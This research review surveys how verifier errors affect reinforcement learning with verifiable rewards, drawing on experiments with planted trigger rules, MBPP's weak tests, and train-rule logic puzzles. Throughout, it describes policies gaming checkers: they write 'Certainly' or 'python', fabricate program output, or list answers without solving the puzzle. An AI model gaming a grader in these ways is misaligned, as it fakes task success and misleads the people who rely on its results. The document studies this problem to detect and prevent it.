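The policy has improved, but half its solutions are still wrong and it has nothing left to learn from these tests. A $J$ that starts positive may not stay positive.

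The model of competing types predicts a tie only if the two kinds of program start out equally common. In that model, the most common type that earns full reward crowds out the others, and the tests also give full reward to programs with the hidden bug. Whichever kind starts out more common, correct or buggy, would therefore replace the other.

This example assumes that the policy trains on the same task many times. With a large dataset, it often sees each problem only a few times (twice in the experiments by Rad and colleagues), so it has little chance to learn one particular faulty program. The outcome then depends on whether the wrong solutions that pass on different problems have anything in common. Ordinary mistakes, such as a misplaced set conversion in one task and a missed edge case in another, may have so little in common that they affect training much like random errors. The argument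 that errors mostly slow training is strongest for such mistakes. It does not cover a feature that earns reward on many problems, such as the triggers that Egashira and colleagues planted.

Plesner and colleagues also tried verifiers whose errors were not random. They replaced the test runs with a language model that judged whether each program would pass by reading it. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% from running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the judge rose. The researchers did only one training run with each judge and did not establish whether the policy had learned to exploit the smaller one.

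## The view that a policy learns to produce what the verifier wrongly accepts

If a verifier accepts every response that has some recognizable feature, even when the answer is wrong, a policy can get more reward by producing that feature more often. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a verifier and tracked what the policy learned. In the worst case, the model solved 20% of its problems before training and less than 1% afterwards, although the verifier's false positive rate was very low at the start.

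### Arithmetic with planted errors

The tasks are sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generates unlimited tasks and computes the right answer to each, so the researchers could measure the true reward of every rollout, which experiments on code can only estimate.

Egashira and colleagues added faulty rules to this error-free verifier and trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on its verdicts. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem. The policy never saw a problem twice, so it could benefit from the verifier's errors only by learning something that worked on new problems, not by memorizing a wrong answer to a particular one.

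Two kinds of rule produced systematic false positives. A near-miss rule accepts any answer whose relative error is below a threshold, either 0.1 or 1. The sum above equals 79.637, so a threshold of 0.1 accepts any answer between about 71.7 and 87.6. A keyword rule accepts any response that contains a certain word, whatever its answer. This rule simulates model judges that a single word can fool.

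After training, the researchers gave each model 500 new problems with 16 attempts at each. The table shows the average share of attempts that were correct:

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Error-free | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random errors, FPR of 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random errors, FPR of 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts near misses, threshold 0.1 | 69.2% | 54.3% |
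| Accepts near misses, threshold 1 | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers cost Qwen 3.4 percentage points and OLMo 6.1. Every planted rule cost far more.

The scores before training understate what the models could already do, because they come from sampling with the full randomness used in training. With less random sampling, Qwen scored 53.3% and OLMo 28.3% without training. Qwen's scores of 64% to 69% after training may therefore be only a modest improvement.

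### Plateau and collapse

With the near-miss rules, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. From then on, almost every rollout earned the reward, so the groups contained no reward differences to learn from. The policy had learned to get roughly the right answer, and exact answers earned no extra reward. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau, meaning that the true reward rises, then settles below the level that error-free training reaches. Making the threshold ten times as large changed the final scores by only two to four points.

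The keyword "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The policy learned to open with "Certainly!" and then work through the sum, mostly correctly. Qwen still solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after error-free training, so it could solve nearly as many problems but did so less reliably.

"Python" led to a collapse, in which the true reward falls during training. The policy wrote a short Python program for the sum instead of adding the word to an otherwise normal solution. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 and earned full reward. After this training, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the problems, even with 16 attempts.

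These outcomes recurred with three random seeds, with the larger OLMo3-32B and with two other variants of GRPO. They did not all occur with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the rule had no effect. The near-miss rules did more damage to this model. Training collapsed at every threshold except the smallest, 0.0001, where it reached a plateau. The answer checker that accepted off-by-one answers in *Where the Verifier Fails* also had a relative tolerance of 0.0001.

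Training with a verifier that makes fewer errors at the start can produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues cut the near-miss interval in half, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the correct one, or only below it. This verifier makes strictly fewer errors than the symmetric one, but its FPR also rose to nearly 1, and the policy ended with lower true reward, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A policy that makes small mistakes is safest aiming for the middle of the interval, which is the correct answer when the interval is symmetric but a wrong answer when it is one-sided.

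Systematic false negatives mostly just delayed training, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every response in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both then improved at arithmetic.

### Predicting which triggers do harm

"Certainly" and "python" both guarantee the reward, so the difference must come from the behaviour that accompanies each word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

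$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

$S_t$ is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that response $i$ would get from an error-free verifier. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct. Its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct rollout and one of the wrong ones, the trigger's conditional advantage is the average of the two, +0.58. If the trigger appears only in wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others on the same problem.

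To test whether this measure predicts the outcome, the researchers sampled 10,240 responses from OLMo and collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then used about 60 of these phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Behaviour after training |
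|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in mostly correct additions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in mostly correct additions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solves the sum without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the instructions and gives no answer |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually produced a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they became more common along with correct solutions. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to a collapse if they were frequent and faded if they were rare. The triggers "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, but the run with one ended close to the error-free level and the run with the other ended near zero.

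The reason a rare trigger would fade is less obvious. The verifier rewards every response that contains it, so GRPO never directly lowers the probability of such a response. But correct solutions without the trigger earn the same reward and can crowd out those with it if they are more common.

Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as a loss of accuracy that follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues give no such formula, and the four runs in the table don't fit it. "To the result" has the largest product of the four in absolute terms, but "reason step by" reduced accuracy far more.

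The experiment covers a narrow range of trigger frequencies, since even the rare triggers appeared in at least one response in twenty. Each data point comes from a single run, and 18 of the runs stopped before the planned 300 steps, often because the policy was collapsing and writing very long responses.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also tried rules that accept a response with the trigger only 80% or 50% of the time. The near-miss and "Certainly" runs improved as this probability fell. With "python", an 80% chance of acceptance greatly delayed learning but no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the rule and learned almost as well as with the error-free verifier.

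This fits the theory of random errors better than it might seem to. A made-up program output that passes 80% of the time earns 0.8 on average, while a correct solution earns 1, so training favours the correct solution. Under the original rule both earned 1, so the reward didn't favour correctness. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the error-free verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty rule applies.

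Some triggers are too hard for the policy to produce reliably. When the verifier accepted any response whose length was within a certain interval, the FPR mostly stayed below 0.3, and training slowed but did not stall. Training suffered more with wide intervals and with an interval near 300, the length to which responses converge in error-free training.

### Using an error-free verifier on some steps

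If a perfect verifier takes too many resources to run at every step, it can be used occasionally. With the error-free verifier on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. With "python", the policy still collapsed at that frequency, only a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the error-free verifier on every second step.

In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The FPR of the faulty verifier still rose to 1. The verifier then accepted every response and had no further influence, so all the learning came from the error-free steps. A policy can therefore be usually right even when the FPR is 1, because the FPR measures only the share of the remaining wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

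### What grows, and by which measure

Whether training has amplified a verifier's errors depends on which quantity is measured. In an idealized example, 20% of a policy's samples on a single task are correct, 5% are wrong but always accepted, and 75% are wrong and always rejected. Suppose training removes the rejected samples and the two accepted types stay in the same ratio. Each becomes four times as common, so training ends with 80% correct and 20% wrong.

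Plain policy gradient on a softmax, the standard way of turning a model's scores into probabilities, doesn't preserve this proportion. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work through an example with one correct type, one wrong type that passes and one that fails. If $p_G$ and $p_H$ are the probabilities of the correct type and the wrong type that passes, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1 - p_G - p_H)(p_H - p_G)$$

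The right side is negative when correct solutions are more common, so their lead grows. In the illustration, they start four times as common. The last column below follows this equation until the verifier accepts 95% of samples:

| | At the start | Proportional growth, at the end | Softmax policy gradient, at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 80% | 91% |
| Wrong but accepted | 5% | 20% | 4% |
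| Wrong and rejected | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| Wrong share of accepted solutions | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| FPR | 6.25% | 100% | 44% |

Under proportional growth, the number of wrong samples that earn reward rises fourfold, the wrong share of accepted solutions stays the same, and wrong samples fall from 80% to 20% of the total. Whether training amplifies errors in this run therefore depends on the measure. The FPR rises sharply even in the last column, where false positives become slightly rarer, because rejected samples decline much faster.

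The softmax rule can equally favor wrong solutions. If the starting shares were reversed, with 5% of samples correct and 20% wrong but accepted, correct solutions would make up only 4% of samples when acceptance reached 95%. Hard tasks with weak tests are the most likely to start out this way.

In Rad and colleagues' model, plain GRPO has the same effect, while a version that penalizes each update for moving the probabilities too far keeps equally rewarded types in the same proportion to one another. Both rules treat the types as separate, but in a language model, an update that makes one solution more likely also changes the probability of others.

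Moya and colleagues give a more general condition for this case, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct solution. The wrong share $q$ of accepted solutions grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected solutions, respectively, more likely. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct solutions over rejected ones favour wrongly accepted ones even more. The second term is never negative, and it grows with the wrong share if the directions are fixed. A shortcut that is easier to learn than correct solutions can therefore overtake them even if it starts in the minority.

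That happened in some of their simulations with a small artificial policy. When 10% of accepted solutions were wrong at the start, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that pass the verifier and 40% that fail. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Training probably favored the wrong responses that pass over the correct ones because copying the hint is much easier than applying the rules.

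### The objection that the errors were planted

The main objection to this evidence is that the researchers introduced the errors themselves. Zhang notes that Egashira and colleagues "injected" their errors, while the errors in Zhang's own study were already in an existing test suite. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that a real verifier may have several interacting faults that depend on the task as well as the response.

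The planted rules were also unusually easy to exploit. Writing "Certainly" earned the reward on all 32,000 problems of a run. A gap in a test suite, like the one that let the misplaced set conversion through, can usually be exploited on only one task.

A later study removes part of the objection, though it concerns model judges rather than tests or rule-based checkers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a model judge as the only source of reward. They didn't plant any faults in the judges. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", and how often each judge accepted them. They multiplied the two rates by the number of responses per step to get the expected number of rewarded responses of each kind per step,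 which they call exposure. For example, if an answer appears in 2% of 256 responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 3.

The policy learned to exploit a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but in only six was this also the pattern that the judge accepted most often. These results may also explain why the policy trained by Huang and colleagues fooled their fine-tuned judge but not the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original model accepted it on only 13%.

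But Lyu and colleagues had to plant the behaviour in the policy by fine-tuning it on data in which each worthless answer pattern made up 0.3% to 4% of the examples. Without this step, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the patterns, and three control runs of 300 steps showed no exploitation. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been about 70 times lower than for any pattern that a policy exploited first.

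Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group, so its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. This suggests the same verifier fault can be harmless in one dataset and damaging in another.

A policy that habitually mishandles some inputs, for example by ignoring empty ones, could earn reward on many tasks, but only where the test suite omits that case. Unless the policy can tell from the task which tests are missing, this habit is more like the "python" rule that worked half the time, which the policy did not exploit, than the rule that always worked.

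## A controlled experiment on the weak tests of MBPP

In an experiment published in July 2026, Zhang looked for amplification without planting any errors. Zhang trained the same small models on the same MBPP tasks, rewarding some runs for passing MBPP's original tests and others for passing the tests that EvalPlus added. With the original tests, about 15% of the accepted solutions were false positives, both early in training and at the end. Models trained with either set of tests did about equally well on new tasks. However, the runs were short and seem to have visited each task only about three times, so the models had little chance to learn which wrong programs would pass.

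### Same tasks, different tests

Zhang trained three models with GRPO: Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each model had five runs of 400 steps with the original tests and five with the extended ones. Both sets of runs used the same random seeds, the same 250 tasks and the same amount of computation. Zhang then evaluated all the trained models with the extended tests on the other 128 tasks in MBPP+ and all 164 in HumanEval+.

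In this experiment, the extended tests include only the ones EvalPlus added, not MBPP's original three. A program could therefore earn reward in the extended-test runs even if it failed an original test, and 1.4% of the rewarded rollouts did.

Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the criteria in writing before seeing any results. The main criterion for calling the weak tests benign was that training on the original tests lowered performance on held-out tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points. False positives also had to become no more common during training.

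Zhang also audited the original tests before training. Each untrained model wrote 16 solutions per task, and Zhang ran them on both suites. If ten of the 16 pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extended ones, the task's error rate is 40%. The audit needs only one round of sampling per model, so if it predicts which tasks will later reward wrong solutions, it would find weak tests with little compute.

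### More reward for the same ability

In the Qwen runs, the average reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. Together with the pass rates that Zhang reports, this gives the following picture of the rollouts in training:

| | Rewarded by original tests | Rewarded by extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that earned reward | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| Rollouts that also passed the extended tests | 50.0% | 50.4% |

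The two policies were almost equally good by the stricter tests, so the extra reward from training with the original tests came from lenient grading. Reward alone would have made the policy trained with the original tests look much better.

On the held-out tasks, the Qwen models trained with extended tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The 95% upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin.

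The margin was large, though, compared with the small gain from training. Both kinds of training raised Qwen's score by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points over all 292 tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. The experiment rules out a large loss of ability, but weak tests could still have substantially reduced how much the model learned. For Llama, the results on held-out MBPP tasks varied so much between runs that even a loss of 1.5 points remains possible.

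The average could also hide harm on particular kinds of task. After seeing the data, Zhang looked separately at the 47 held-out MBPP tasks where the audit had found false positives in Qwen's solutions. The models trained with extended tests were 1.60 points ahead on these tasks and level on the other 81. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference, and without them it was no longer distinguishable from zero. With DeepSeek, the models trained with extended tests were 1.39 points behind. Zhang therefore treats the result as exploratory, and it is too fragile to count as evidence that weak tests harm particular abilities.

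### Four false-positive shares and their denominators

The paper gives four figures for how common false positives were in the Qwen experiment. All of them count solutions that pass the original tests and fail the extended ones, but the denominators differ:

| Share of false positives | Denominator |
|---|---|
| 15.30% | The untrained model's solutions that passed the original tests |
| 14.5% in the first quarter of training, 15.2% in the last | Rollouts that earned reward |
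| 8.82% | "Rewarded rollouts" in one passage, all rollouts in another |
| About 18%, implied by a pass rate of 0.82 on the extended tests | Rollouts that earned reward |

The 8.82% must be a share of all rollouts, including the rejected ones. If 58.8% of rollouts earned reward and 50.0% passed both suites, then 8.8% passed only the original tests. That is 15.0% of the rewarded rollouts, which matches the second row of the table.

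The last figure, 15.0%, does not match the exact pass rate of 0.824, which would make 17.6% of the rewarded rollouts false positives. The same calculation for DeepSeek and Llama gives a similar mismatch, so the cause is probably systematic. Zhang may have averaged over tasks instead of rollouts, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

None of the four is the FPR. About half of Qwen's rollouts failed the stricter tests, and the original tests accepted 8.8 of every 50 such rollouts, an FPR of about 18%. This matches the last row of the table only by coincidence, because the FPR for DeepSeek and Llama works out to about 11%.

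### Why Zhang confirmed only about half of them as wrong

All of these figures treat a program as wrong if it fails the extended tests, which have faults of their own. Zhang had planned to check the labels on a small sample before training. In the first sample of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In a second sample of 20 programs that had been classed as wrong, Zhang overturned six verdicts. Zhang then gave up on sampling and classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs under written rules for each task.

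The rules excuse a program if the only tests it fails are faulty or unfair. Task 806, for example, asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites the longest run so far with the latest one, so for "Aaa" it returns 0 instead of 1. As a result, 48 of the task's 102 extended tests expect a wrong answer.

The other excuses are inputs that the task rules out, conventions that the task doesn't mention, and running out of time or memory. Four tasks show how much these matter:

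| Task | Why programs failed the extended tests | Confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 267 | Three inputs are decimals such as 1000000.0, but the task allows only integers | 0 of 97 |
| 639 | The task is to remove names that start with a lowercase letter, but the reference also checks the other letters | 0 of 73 |
| 771 | One test asks whether an empty string has balanced brackets, which the task leaves undefined | 21 of 81 |
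| 781 | Correct but slow programs time out on large inputs | 2 of 78 |

Under the first version of the rules, 68.84% of the false positives counted as wrong. As Zhang found more faulty tests, the share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, or 1,342 of the 2,821 programs. Each new rule could only excuse more programs, so the revisions worked against Zhang's claim that the tests had rewarded real bugs. The drops also suggest that another round of checking might lower the share further. The 95% confidence interval for the final share is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the false positives are concentrated in a few tasks.

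The share of confirmed errors was much higher, 80.8%, when Zhang calculated it for each task separately and then averaged over tasks. The overall share is lower because a few tasks with faulty extended tests, like those in the table, contributed many programs that were not wrong.

If 15.0% of the rewarded rollouts were false positives and 47.57% of those were confirmed as wrong, about 7% of the rewarded rollouts contained a confirmed bug. The true share may be higher, because Zhang examined only programs that failed the extended tests, which also miss some errors.

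For DeepSeek, Zhang confirmed 45.37% of the false positives as wrong, which is close to the figure for Qwen. The share for Llama was 62.78%, but Zhang checked those programs less thoroughly. Llama's share would probably fall with more checking, as Qwen's did.

One person made all of these rulings. As a partial check, Zhang had two larger language models read confirmed errors and correct solutions from the DeepSeek and Llama runs, without labels and without running the code. In about 90% of pairs with one program of each kind, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the correct one as more likely to pass. GPT-5.6 did so in about 96% of pairs, but it had previously seen part of the project's code. These results support the labels, although both models could make the same mistakes as the person they are checking.

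### Most false positives came from a few tasks

The audit before training predicted well which tasks would produce false positives. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's error rate in the audit and its share of false positives in the Qwen training runs was 0.80, and it changed little after accounting for task difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama.

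The audit had found false positives in Qwen's solutions to 77 of the 250 training tasks. In training, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

A high correlation is expected if training barely changes the model. A policy that improves by 2 points will mostly make the same mistakes, and the same tests will miss them. This does not make the audit less useful, since its purpose is to find weak tests before training begins.

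But sixteen samples are too few to establish that a task has no false positives. False positives appeared in the training rollouts on 74 tasks where the audit had found none. On the tasks with no false positives in the audit, a median of 14 solutions passed the original tests. If 5% of a task's accepted solutions are wrong, a sample of 14 has a 49% chance of containing none of them. Most of the gaps in the tests that the audit missed were small like this, and including the extra tasks hardly changed the overall share of false positives.

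Zhang estimates that repairing the tests of 18 tasks, or 7% of the training set, would remove about half of the false positives. Zhang based this estimate on counts from the finished runs and did not repair the tests and train again. Some of the 18 tasks are included because their extended tests are faulty. Repairing the extended tests would correct the count of false positives but would not stop the original tests from rewarding wrong code.

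Thirteen tasks were among the 20 worst in all five Qwen runs. The error rates of individual tasks also correlated between the three models, at 0.69 to 0.75, so repairing the tests for one model would probably help when training another.

### No growth over 400 or 800 steps

The original tests often rewarded the policy for writing wrong programs. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted rollout, every accepted rollout was a false positive. In such a group, GRPO reinforces only false positives.

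These groups were concentrated in tasks where the audit had found that every accepted solution was a false positive. When the tests accepted some but not all of the rollouts on such a task, 94.6% of the accepted rollouts were false positives, and only 14.9% of the groups contained a correct solution that GRPO could reinforce. On tasks where the audit had found no false positives, 98.8% of the groups contained one.

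The share of rewarded rollouts that were false positives showed no clear trend over 400 steps for Qwen and Llama, and fell slightly for DeepSeek. The share would have grown if the policy had learned to exploit the weak tests.

To check whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang trained DeepSeek and Llama again from the beginning for 800 steps, with three seeds for each kind of test. Zhang preregistered this experiment too. The main measure was the share of groups in which every accepted rollout was a false positive:

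| | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of such groups, 400-step runs | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Change per 100 steps in the 800-step runs, in percentage points | not run | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 90% confidence interval | | −0.33 to +0.31 | −0.77 to +0.75 |
| Smallest increase per 100 steps that the runs could reliably detect | | 0.43 | 1.0 |

The last row amounts to an increase of about 3.4 points for DeepSeek and 8 points for Llama over 800 steps. The DeepSeek result is reasonable evidence against rapid growth. The Llama result is much weaker evidence, since Zhang calculates that the runs had a 63% chance of missing an increase of about four points.

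The FPR can rise even when false positives remain a constant share of the accepted rollouts. In the longer DeepSeek runs, the share of correct solutions rose by about 6 percentage points. Suppose it rose from 35% to 41% of all rollouts while false positives remained 15% of the accepted ones. The FPR would then have risen from about 10% to 12%, because accepted programs, both correct and incorrect, would have displaced rejected ones, as in the earlier example of proportional growth.

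In the longer Llama runs, the share of rewarded rollouts that were confirmed errors fell by 0.25 percentage points per 100 steps. Most of the fall came early, when correct solutions were increasing fastest. Zhang found no clear sign in the second half of training that the policy was writing fewer wrong programs that passed the tests, and concluded that the share fell because the number of correct solutions grew.

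### Errors that the untrained models already made

Zhang argues that the original tests select mistakes that a model already makes, and that training does not teach it new ones. To test this, Zhang picked 11 tasks on which false positives repeatedly produced the same wrong output, and sampled new solutions from the three untrained models. On nine of the 11 tasks, the untrained models' false positives gave that output at least as often as the trained models' did, though the count ranged from seven to ten depending on how Zhang combined the three models.

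This is good evidence that the errors existed before training. It is weaker evidence about amplification, because the comparison covers only programs that had already passed the original tests. Those programs could become more common without any change in the kinds of mistake they contain. The 11 tasks also include all four tasks in the table of excused failures above, for which most or all of the supposedly wrong outputs came from acceptable programs.

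Two other results give more direct evidence on whether training amplified false positives. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs. If the policy had found a wrong program that reliably earned reward, it should have started to repeat it. Zhang also measured the probabilities that the trained DeepSeek and Llama models assigned to their own correct solutions and false positives. After adjusting for the greater length of the false positives, training had not detectably favoured them over correct solutions.

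A search through the false positives of all three models found no signs that the models had exploited the grader. The false positives appear to be ordinary mistakes that differ from task to task, whereas the keyword in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues earned reward on every problem. This may explain why the outcomes were so different. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that, with planted wrong answers and a fixed FPR, training suppressed answers that the verifier accepted on only a few problems and amplified those that it accepted on many.

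The results also do not fully match the theory of Rad and colleagues, which predicts that false positives will eventually disappear under tests like MBPP's. Only the DeepSeek runs showed a decline, and it was small, but 400 steps may be too few for the predicted decline to appear.

### Few visits to each task

The main reason for caution is that the runs were short. The published counts imply 16 rollouts per step, or two groups of eight. A 400-step run would therefore contain 800 groups, enough to cover each of the 250 tasks about three times, and the 800-step runs would have covered each task about six times. Plesner and colleagues covered each of their MBPP problems about 33 times.

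The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task, and the policy trains on each task three times, so it has few chances to learn which wrong program passes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on a large dataset than about long training on a small one.

The models were also small and the tasks short. Zhang acknowledges that larger models might exploit weak tests in ways these models could not, and that other researchers have found more exploitation on longer tasks. No other group has repeated the experiment. Zhang is the only author. Language models wrote and ran most of the code and drafted the paper, but Zhang made the final decisions and had the main figures recalculated from the raw data.

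There is some evidence from a larger model and harder tasks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs from the SWE-Gym dataset. They wrote additional tests for 143 tasks and applied them to patches that had earned reward in runs without those tests. The additional tests rejected about 19% of the patches throughout training, so the false positives they could detect became neither more nor less common. But these tests caught only about a quarter of the known false positives in a sample, and the model went through the tasks only two and a half times.

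## Training runs in which reward and correctness drifted apart

False positives did not become more common in Zhang's runs on MBPP, but two other studies of checkers with fixed rules suggest that they can. In one, researchers at NVIDIA added problems with poor tests to their training data, and accuracy on new problems fell suddenly partway through training. In the other, a model learned to pass the checker on logic puzzles without solving them.

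### Weak tests in the AceReason-Nemotron experiments

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on code. The 8,520 coding problems came from competition websites such as AtCoder and LeetCode. The researchers had removed problems with weak or incorrect tests, problems with several acceptable answers, and problems that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts.

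To show why this filtering mattered, they ran two further experiments with faulty problems mixed into the training data:

| | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Problems added | Tests that the researchers could not verify, or that the official solution failed | Weak tests that wrong programs can pass |
| Accuracy on new problems | Stopped improving early, at a lower level | Dropped suddenly midway through training |
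| Cause suggested by Chen and colleagues | The policy abandons correct algorithms that the tests reject | The policy ignores edge cases or writes brute-force programs that are too slow |

So it was the false negatives that caused early stagnation, and the false positives that made a policy worse after it had improved.

Some of the weak tests came from the training set of DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model that Agentica and Together AI trained on 24,000 problems. VentureBeat claimed in *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* that good problems and a reward only for passing all the sampled tests kept the model from learning to handle simple cases without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found programs that passed all of DeepCoder's selected tests but failed the official ones.

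But weak tests in a dataset evidently do not always ruin a model trained on it. After two and a half weeks of training on this data, DeepCoder scored 57.9% on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of recent competition problems, while the 14-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues started from scored 53.1%.

The sudden drop is also hard to attribute to false positives alone. Chen and colleagues added unfiltered data, and they describe open coding datasets as having noisy problem statements as well as weak tests. Some of the added problems probably had several acceptable answers, so their tests would also have rejected correct programs. The researchers present their explanation for the drop as a suspicion, and they do not say how many weak problems they added or whether they repeated the run. They also do not report how many of the rewarded programs were wrong at different points in training, which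 a test of amplification would require.

### Logic puzzles solved by listing the answers

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, provide clearer evidence because they scored the same outputs with a flawed checker and a stricter one throughout training. Their puzzles describe several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and the model has to find a rule that explains the labels. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that trains with a red car go east.

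The flawed checker tests only whether the answer gives every train the right label, so it also accepts "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which repeats the labels without explaining them. Helff and colleagues call this kind of checking extensional verification.

The stricter checker renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other attributes. If train0 becomes t1, a rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train0 no longer applies to anything. Helff and colleagues call this isomorphic verification, and they count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the flawed check but fails the stricter one. The stricter check can still accept a bad rule, such as one based on an attribute that fits the examples by coincidence.

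The researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open reasoning model, for about 500 steps each. The runs differed only in whether a flawed checker or a stricter one gave the reward, which had a maximum of 10. In the run that used the flawed checker, the reward and the stricter checker's score rose together until about step 250. The reward then continued to rise while the stricter checker's score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the run that used the stricter checker for the reward, the gap between the two checkers' scores stayed near zero.

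If each checker gave every answer either 0 or 10, a gap of 3.5 points means that about 35% of the answers were shortcuts. After the stricter score levelled off, all the growth in reward came from shortcuts, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong must have risen. Training therefore amplified the errors even by this measure, which stayed flat on MBPP. But the stricter score only stopped rising, whereas accuracy in the AceReason-Nemotron experiment fell.

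Each checker had only one run, and both runs used the same model and the same kind of puzzle. Even so, comparing the runs isolates the effect of the checker much better than adding a different set of problems does.

### Shortcuts in models that were already trained

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to existing models, with one attempt at each. The puzzles come in four tiers of difficulty, with 250 in each tier. Nearly all the shortcuts appeared in the upper two:

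| Model | Solved, medium | Solved, hard | Shortcuts, medium | Shortcuts, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 74% | 44% | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 50% | 23% | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 26% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 3% | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 11% | 2% | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 11% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

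The researchers conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. They had to assume how OpenAI had trained its models. RLVR was not enough to cause shortcuts, since both sizes of OLMo-3 tested had been trained with it and produced none. A more likely cause is training with a checker that rewards shortcuts, as in the controlled experiment.

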